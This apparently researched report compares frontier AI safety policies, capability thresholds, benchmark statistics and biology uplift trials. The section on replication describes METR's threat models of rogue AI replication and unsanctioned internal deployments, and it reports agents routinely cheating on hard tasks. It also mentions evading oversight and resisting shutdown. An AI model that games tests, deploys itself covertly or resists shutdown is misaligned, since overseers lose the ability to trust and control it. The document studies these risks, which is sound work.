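OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it sets a score in advance that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order slower checks, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or laboratory studies by outside groups. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges the evidence as a whole and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

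OpenAI's tests are meant to find the most an attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI uses the highest settings, its best supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. ARC Prize takes nearly the opposite approach, preferring a plain and uniform harness.

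Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. An early version of its policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, including a set of autonomous tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to argue that its models are far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide, so it publishes its reasoning every three to six months instead. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents the case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

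Anthropic's policy doesn't mention ARC-AGI or Humanity's Last Exam, so no score on either is a trigger. OpenAI also doesn't mention them in its thresholds or in its account of how it measures capabilities. The scores it does use come from tests about a particular danger. Its biology example checks whether a model can supply sensitive information, help troubleshoot laboratory work and use relevant online tools. OpenAI will track a danger only if it can find or build tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Neither benchmark would be a good test of this kind in biology, because both deliberately leave out the specialist knowledge closest to the threat.

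Google DeepMind (2025) also combines tests with judgment. It describes early-warning evaluations, followed by a broader analysis of what the model can do and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

A general benchmark could therefore still influence a decision informally. A committee that weighs all the evidence may well look at puzzle and exam scores, and a surprising jump could prompt further tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about which evaluations count, so that outsiders have to look in the reports that accompany each new model. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to treat a model as safe because it fails a general benchmark, and the reassuring argument would need such a promise.

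The companies' recent decisions also relied on judgment. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited internal evaluations and expert assessments when it first concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its model Astra. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

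Sometimes testing existing models cannot settle whether a threshold has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier statement is about a single model.

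### Independent accounts of replication

The companies have written so little about replication that outside researchers have done more to break it into parts. METR's rogue replication threat model, published in November 2024, describes AI agents that replicate outside anyone's control until there are a great many copies. METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden copies, according to the summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR still gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat because it considered measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt more urgent.

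That choice supports part of the argument from efficient learning. METR evidently thought that a system would need to adapt in order to replicate at scale, and that measuring adaptation directly was a better use of effort than rehearsing replication. But measuring how well a system adapts over weeks of work with real tools is different from measuring whether it can work out the rule of a small game.

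METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026, with access to each company's most capable internal model. It was concerned about rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. Of these three, only means is about skill. Opportunity depends on what the company lets its agents reach and how closely it watches them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes the motive to training that rewards models for being very aggressive about appearing to solve a problem, and quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A company could therefore change the opportunity, and perhaps the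 motive, without changing its agents' benchmark scores.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides replication into four abilities in its test suite RepliBench (2025): obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up copies on new computers, and keeping them running for a long time. This division makes testing easier because evaluators can try each part separately and safely. But a system could pass tests of all four abilities and still fail to combine them while someone was trying to stop it.

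The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by many governments, takes a broader view of loss of control. It emphasizes the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and keep others from taking countermeasures. Overcoming an opponent is central to the threat it describes but hardly features in the institute's four abilities.

### Six demands on each threat

The table compares the four threats on six demands, using the wording of the policies and the independent accounts. "Stated" means at least one source names the demand. "Implied" means no one could plausibly do what the source describes without meeting the demand. A demand may fall on the AI system, the people who use it, or both.

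| Demand | Biological weapons | Cyber offense | Autonomous replication | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about novel problems | Implied, for new weapons only | Stated, for one route to Critical | Implied | Implied, for replacing all researchers |
| Expert recall | Stated | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied |
| Long error-free execution | Implied, for work without a human | Stated, but only the length | Stated, but only the length | Implied |
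| Hands-on skill | Stated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Resources and access | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated, as a limit on cost |
| Adaptation to an opponent | Not mentioned | Implied | Stated | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" is weak evidence that a threat does not require a skill, because authors leave out what they take for granted. No threshold mentions understanding written instructions, although a model without that skill would be useless for almost everything in the table. The need for some ability to handle unfamiliar problems may go unstated for the same reason. The thresholds also mostly describe results, such as what a novice could achieve with the model's help, rather than the skills that produce them.

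The policies are also not independent of one another. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria and that its reports parallel Anthropic's. Ease of measurement also affects what the companies include. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. The table is therefore better evidence of what informed people worry about than of what a catastrophe requires.

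Resources and access is the only demand that at least one source states for every threat, and it is not a skill. For cyber offense, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access". For AI research, Anthropic's condition requires models to replace its staff at no more than five times the cost, so a capable system that cost more would not count. Neither ARC-AGI nor Humanity's Last Exam measures whether a system or its user can get money, equipment or a way into a network.

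The need for expert recall is clearest in biology, where OpenAI's definition refers to "access to expert knowledge" and Anthropic's upper threshold is about replacing scarce specialists. A model could hardly carry out cyber offense or AI research without knowing the field well. Replication seems to need ordinary technical competence more than rare knowledge, and none of the accounts of it names a specialist subject. In every case, the knowledge needed is much narrower than the range Humanity's Last Exam covers.

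Long error-free execution requires a system both to work for a long time and to avoid errors. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy, one of its research categories, as carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. RepliBench likewise includes keeping copies running for long periods. Neither requires the system to avoid errors, as long as it can repair them.

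Hands-on skill appears only in biology, where OpenAI's definition includes help with laboratory work. At the lower threshold, a person has to do that work, so the model's relevant skill is teaching or guiding someone who lacks practice. At the upper threshold, machines might replace the person. A written exam may not reliably show whether a model can guide a person through the work or whether machines can do it.

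In the bottom row, the cyber offense cell is the hardest to judge. It reads "implied" because the "real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's Critical threshold usually have people watching them. But "hardened" describes defenses set up beforehand, which a system could in principle defeat without facing a person who responds, so a literal reader could reasonably choose "not mentioned". The wording for replication is clearer, because resisting shutdown requires someone who is trying to shut the system down. In biology, Anthropic does write about "continually adaptive attackers", but it means human users who adapt to get around the safeguards on its models.

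The ability to solve novel problems is the hardest skill to classify, and it bears most directly on ARC-AGI. For replication, the only textual evidence for this skill is that OpenAI puts the word "adaptation" in the category's name, without explaining it in the definition, and that METR chose to measure adaptation. In cyber offense, finding an unknown flaw is novel in one sense, but the flaw may belong to a type that a model has seen thousands of times in training. Replacing every researcher at an AI company would presumably include replacing the ones who have original ideas, but doubling the rate of progress might not require models to have such ideas. Anthropic could cross its threshold with models that had never proposed a new research direction, if they ran ordinary experiments quickly and cheaply enough and the people directing them supplied the ideas.

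## Statistics: do benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities move together?

The safety policies do not treat danger as depending on puzzle or exam scores, but the scores could still serve as a warning if dangerous abilities rise with them. Of the four possible relations between a skill and a danger, a correlation by itself can establish only that the two grow together. To study this, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculate how much of the variation a single number per model can explain.

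### How researchers extract a common factor

Principal component analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to the same average and spread, so that a hard test with low scores counts as much as an easy one, and then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. This sum, the first principal component, serves as a general capability score for each model. Its share of the total variance measures how well one number summarizes the whole table. Factor analysis is a similar method that models only the variation the benchmarks have in common, so shares from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

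A high share mostly restates the average correlation. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, then

share = [1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*] / *K*

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.675 among twelve benchmarks for chat models. With those numbers, the formula gives 70% for the first component's share of the variance, and the measured share was 70.8%.

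The method produces a general component whenever all the correlations are positive, whatever causes them. Children's shoe sizes, vocabularies and running speeds would yield a strong general component because all three increase with age, even though a large vocabulary doesn't depend on having big feet.

### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

Ren and colleagues tested fairly directly whether general capability and dangerous capability rise together. They computed general capability scores for 27 base models and, separately, for 26 models tuned for chat. They compared the chat models' scores with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a written test of hazardous knowledge. The correlations were 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. The paper reports them as negative only because it counts ignorance of hazardous material as safety.

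For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. So in 2024, hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability about as closely as two tests of the same school subject correlate with each other. Using the same method, Ren and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

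This is good evidence that general benchmarks tracked hazardous knowledge on written tests, but the policies address practical help. Accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The general benchmarks also included a medical exam and a broad knowledge test, so some of the correlation is between one exam and another. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 70 billion, and almost any two abilities would correlate across such a range.

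### One number for many models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a capabilities index that works even when models have not taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

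The fit is good for such a simple model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. The index also predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.75 on their own. Several threat models involve long autonomous work, so this somewhat supports using general scores as a warning.

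The errors have a pattern, though. Anthropic's models did better than the index predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on a visual one, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the visual one. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that companies optimize for different things.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, examines the variance left after the first component, which captured about half. A second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates software and negative weight to some vision and advanced mathematics tests. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

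The essay offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers pay for them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author saw the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and heavy spending on specialized training data as stronger evidence.

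Which explanation is right matters a great deal for safety. If the link is deep, a model that did badly on a sound general benchmark would probably be a poor hacker too. But if the link is contingent, a developer could train a model to hack better without improving its puzzle skill.

Several other researchers have found a dominant factor. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found one in a sample from a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one among widely used models. Krakauer (2026) found one in a small sample in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and Zhu (2026) found one in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 in *One Capability or Many?*.

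| Study | Sample | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 models | 85% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models, 12 benchmarks | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 benchmarks | 70.8% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
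| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of the shared variance |

The spread from 50% to 90% probably comes more from the choice of models, tests and methods than from anything about AI. For example, Krakauer's five benchmarks include two of mathematics, while Epoch AI's include computer games and operating a desktop. None of these analyses includes ARC-AGI-3, so even the strongest of them provides little evidence about whether skill at unfamiliar games correlates with dangerous capabilities.

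### Why years of data overstate the link

Suppose two skills are unrelated, so that scores on them are uncorrelated among models from the same year. Suppose also that the average score on each rises by 20 points a year, and that scores within a year have a standard deviation of 5 points. Pooling four years of models will then produce a correlation of about 0.95. The yearly rise contributes a variance of 500 to each skill, and the differences within a year contribute only 25, so the correlation is 500 / 525.

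Krakauer makes the same point about real models. Each is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, not an independent draw from a population, so late models do better at everything than early ones. Models also learn from overlapping text, and developers work to raise their scores on the well-known benchmarks.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the trend from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, and some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

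Developers of leading models seldom publish their sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the sample cannot show how much of the factor is due to time. Adjusting for date also removes real progress. If new training methods improved reasoning, and better reasoning improved everything else, the adjustment would wrongly remove part of that effect.

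A dominant factor remains in both studies, so calendar time and model size are not the whole explanation. Zhu also tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or computer-based work from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors raised this to 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

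The factor may have weakened as models have specialized. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks peaked at 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The last group contained only four models, too few to confirm a change.

A dangerous ability can also depart from its own trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A forecaster who extended the cyber trend would therefore have expected Mythos Preview's ability about 7 months too late. Puzzle scores are more loosely linked to cyber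 ability, so there is no obvious reason a forecast based on them would have been better.

### Jagged profiles

A common factor describes how models differ from one another, so it does not show that any model is equally good at everything. If every model in a sample scored zero on some ability, the scores for that ability would not vary, and the analysis could not detect the gap.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) looks for such gaps. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human cognition that distinguishes fluid from crystallized intelligence. It scores AI systems on ten domains, each worth 10 points.

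| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now obsolete, but they illustrate a jagged profile well. The total score more than doubled in two years, while the score for storing new information long-term stayed at 0. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, the domain closest to what ARC-AGI tests, rose from 0 to 7.

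The equal weights are a choice, and no threat model uses them. A system that cannot remember what it has learned might fail at running itself for months, whatever its total score, but the same weakness would hardly matter for writing attack code in an afternoon. Developers can also compensate for a weakness with software, for instance by letting a model keep notes in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is, although an attacker would use them anyway.

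### Models from one season

Comparing models that came out within months of one another removes most of the time trend. The table shows some of the scores from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. It compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with three of Anthropic's Claude models. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can develop working attacks from known software flaws.

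| Benchmark | Opus 5 | Sol | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.6% | – | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | 7.8% | 99.9% | – | – |
| ExploitBench | 70% | 78.5% | 100% | – | – |
| ExploitGym | 22.0% | 30.3% | 42.4% | 30.4% | 28.4% |

Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but did worse on both tests of attack development. Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam but led it by 12 points on ExploitGym. Neither puzzle scores nor exam scores, then, reliably rank models by offensive skill.

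One vendor compiled the table, and the test conditions differ between models. OpenAI removed ExploitGym's six-hour limit for its own two models, but reports that this made little difference because they were fast enough. Fable's ExploitGym scores come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also ran Astra without its usual safeguards on the attack tests, while Opus 5's scores would have been lowered by any refusals. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves.

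The contrast between Opus 5 and Sol is the less reliable of the two reversals, because Sol's 7.8% comes from the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. The Opus 5 score does not depend on OpenAI's reporting, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified result of 30.16%. That score might have been higher still, since ARC Prize had time to test the model only at its second-highest reasoning setting.

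Comparing models from one developer, Anthropic, avoids some of these problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the company's Fable-class models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, well below Opus 5. But Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 on ExploitGym, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. So the model with the higher ARC-AGI-3 score was again weaker at cyberattack tasks.

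One possible reason, according to Anthropic, is that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on the two attack benchmarks with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. Some of the difference may therefore also come from how well the models sustain long work.

OpenAI's reporting is less likely to explain the reversal on Humanity's Last Exam, since the company had no reason to understate Astra's score. Still, four or five models are far too few for a reliable correlation. A rank correlation runs from −1, when two tests rank the models in opposite orders, to +1, when the orders match. Between Humanity's Last Exam and ExploitGym, it is −0.2 for the four models with both scores and +1 without Astra. Between ARC-AGI-2 and ExploitGym, it is +0.5 for all five models,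 but their ARC-AGI-2 scores are within six points of one another and close to the maximum.

Reversals like these show that the model with the higher general score is not always the more dangerous one. They do not show that attacks can be developed without expert knowledge, because every model in the table has a lot of it. Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If 7.8% were a fair measure of its skill at unfamiliar problems, developing attacks would seem to need very little of that skill.

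### How much of a score is measurement error

Sol's official score was probably not a fair measure. The two settings that OpenAI changed raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and that 25-point gain is larger than the 22.4-point gap between Sol and Opus 5 in the table. We can't simply add the gain to Sol's official score, which comes from a different set of games, but the gain is large enough to make the ranking uncertain.

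ARC Prize has published an unusually complete set of results for Astra, with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model's score on the same benchmark thus ranges from 17.5% to 99.9%. The effort setting greatly affects the score with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down for itself between moves, but hardly matters with the other harness. With the standard harness, the model even did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. The better results also cost less, about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000 with the standard harness, because the model did not have to keep repeating its earlier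 thinking.

Outside developers have reported higher scores on the public games. The makers of Schema, a specialized harness, reported about 99% with unchanged models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that logs its moves and learns from the bad ones. Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels, and that the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.42% by learning from manuals the GPT-5.6 agent wrote.

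These results are self-reported, and anyone can study the public games in advance. Other entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* range from 20.5% to 78.4% on those games. A game is no longer unfamiliar to a model that has read its manual, so Gemini's score isn't evidence of fluid intelligence. But a manual would help an attacker in the same way, and the weaker model could then do things that its unaided score did not suggest.

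Random error of this kind makes correlations look weaker than they are. If a test's reliability is the share of its variance that does not come from error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.62. A comparison within one season can therefore understate the link between puzzle scores and dangerous capabilities, while data from many years can overstate it. Nobody has measured the reliabilities needed to tell how far apart these two estimates are. A harness can also suit one company's models better than another's. This error isn't purely random, and no formula corrects for it.

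The attack benchmarks also have flaws. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its software vulnerabilities permit the attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score. Astra's 42.4% is about two thirds of that maximum.

Some of the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. FutureHouse (2025), a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, estimated in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that published research contradicts 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. For example, one question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is "oganesson", an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms and which may not be a gas. The exam's organizers later estimated an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for the biology, chemistry and health answers, and about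 15% across the public questions.

The organizers' selection method helps explain this. They kept questions that the leading models got wrong, but a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong reference answers, and no model matched them. All 3,500 would then pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to human review. FutureHouse also pointed out that reviewers did not have to check a full justification if that would take more than five minutes.

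If 15% of the answers are wrong, a perfect expert would score about 85%, and Fable 5.2's 74.2% is only about 11 points below that. The errors matter less for comparing models that take the same exam, since all of them usually lose the point when the reference answer is wrong. Chance alone is unlikely to explain Fable 5.1's lead of almost eight percentage points over Astra, because the standard error of each score on 2,500 questions is about one point.

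The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions. Fewer errors in the answer key should make the scores easier to interpret. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

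## Controlled trials in biology: does exam knowledge turn into practical ability?

In biology, researchers have tested whether people can put a model's knowledge to use, which correlations between benchmark scores cannot show. They gave people an AI system and measured how much better they did at realistic work. The published definitions of biological risk also put more weight on expert knowledge than those of the other three threats, so a high score on an expert exam should be most informative about biological risk.

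### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from April 2025, is the closest thing to an expert exam in dangerous biology. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, created it, TIME reported. Virologists with PhDs wrote and checked the 322 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. The questions, many of which include images, are about troubleshooting laboratory work. The researchers wanted questions that a web search could not answer, because much of what a working virologist knows comes from experience and is hard to find in print.

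It is still a written test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a recent model, notes that the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material, so a score reflects relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, and o3 outscored 94% of them. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that the top score on the text-only questions had already risen more than fourfold since November 2022. A year after the test came out, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests.

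The experts averaged only 22%, but the scoring was strict. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. If a list has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, they get the question right only 22% of the time. Someone who is right about each statement 85% of the time gets 44%. So o3's score could be double the experts' even if its knowledge was only moderately better. The experts also had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues as they would at work.

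Zhang and colleagues also tested models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the best model working alone got 21.1% right. Models of that generation therefore outperformed specialists in practical virology while still getting most of the broad exam wrong.

### Novices answering questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested whether people with little or no experience of complex biology could draw on this expertise. They used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer computing tasks. Most of them did a single task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up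 to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those working with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

Novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure and its 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 are odds ratios. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

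| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

In the last row, the AI did much better alone than with a novice. On tests like these, a person who copied the model's answer would often have done better than one who tried to help. The gain therefore mainly shows that the models knew the answers and that novices could get some of those answers from them, without showing that the novices had learned to do anything.

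On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8%, well above the best model alone. But a few participants found the questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

Only one of the eight sets of tasks showed no benefit from AI. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2% on it, and those with AI scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this set, and they suspect that participants therefore had to read the right source but not find it. If so, much of the AI's value in the other sets lay in finding information. This result is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers omitted a required part of the instructions by mistake and models sometimes refused to help.

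Ten people produced most of the written answers, which is a small sample however many questions they answered. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which an ordinary beginner would not have.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran the largest trial of practical work. Earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people or been brief. According to METR (2026), the aim was to find out whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks that they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

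The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modeled a longer virology procedure. They received goals but no instructions. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

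The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the trial could not measure any effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

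Other measures favored AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. On one task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

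Despite these figures, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost some confidence that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

### Whole plans on paper

AI also helps much less when people have to produce a whole plan, even if nobody carries it out. The manual skill that laboratory work requires may therefore not fully explain the gap between the two studies.

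Amazon tested this in a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The study recruited 527 people with a little relevant education, 139 of them for biology. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attacker, either with a model that Amazon had not yet released or with only a search engine. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

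The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Biology did not meet this standard and showed the least improvement of the four fields. Yet the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology cases, almost twice the researchers' threshold for a notable result. The model often taught like an expert in all four fields, but it materially improved people's plans only in the radiological field. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks alone cannot predict these effects.

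The standard is strict, so "no material uplift" does not rule out some help. The grades are also predictions, since no one could ethically carry out the plans. An earlier RAND study, which Gupta and colleagues summarize, also found no significant difference between planning teams with and without a language model, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

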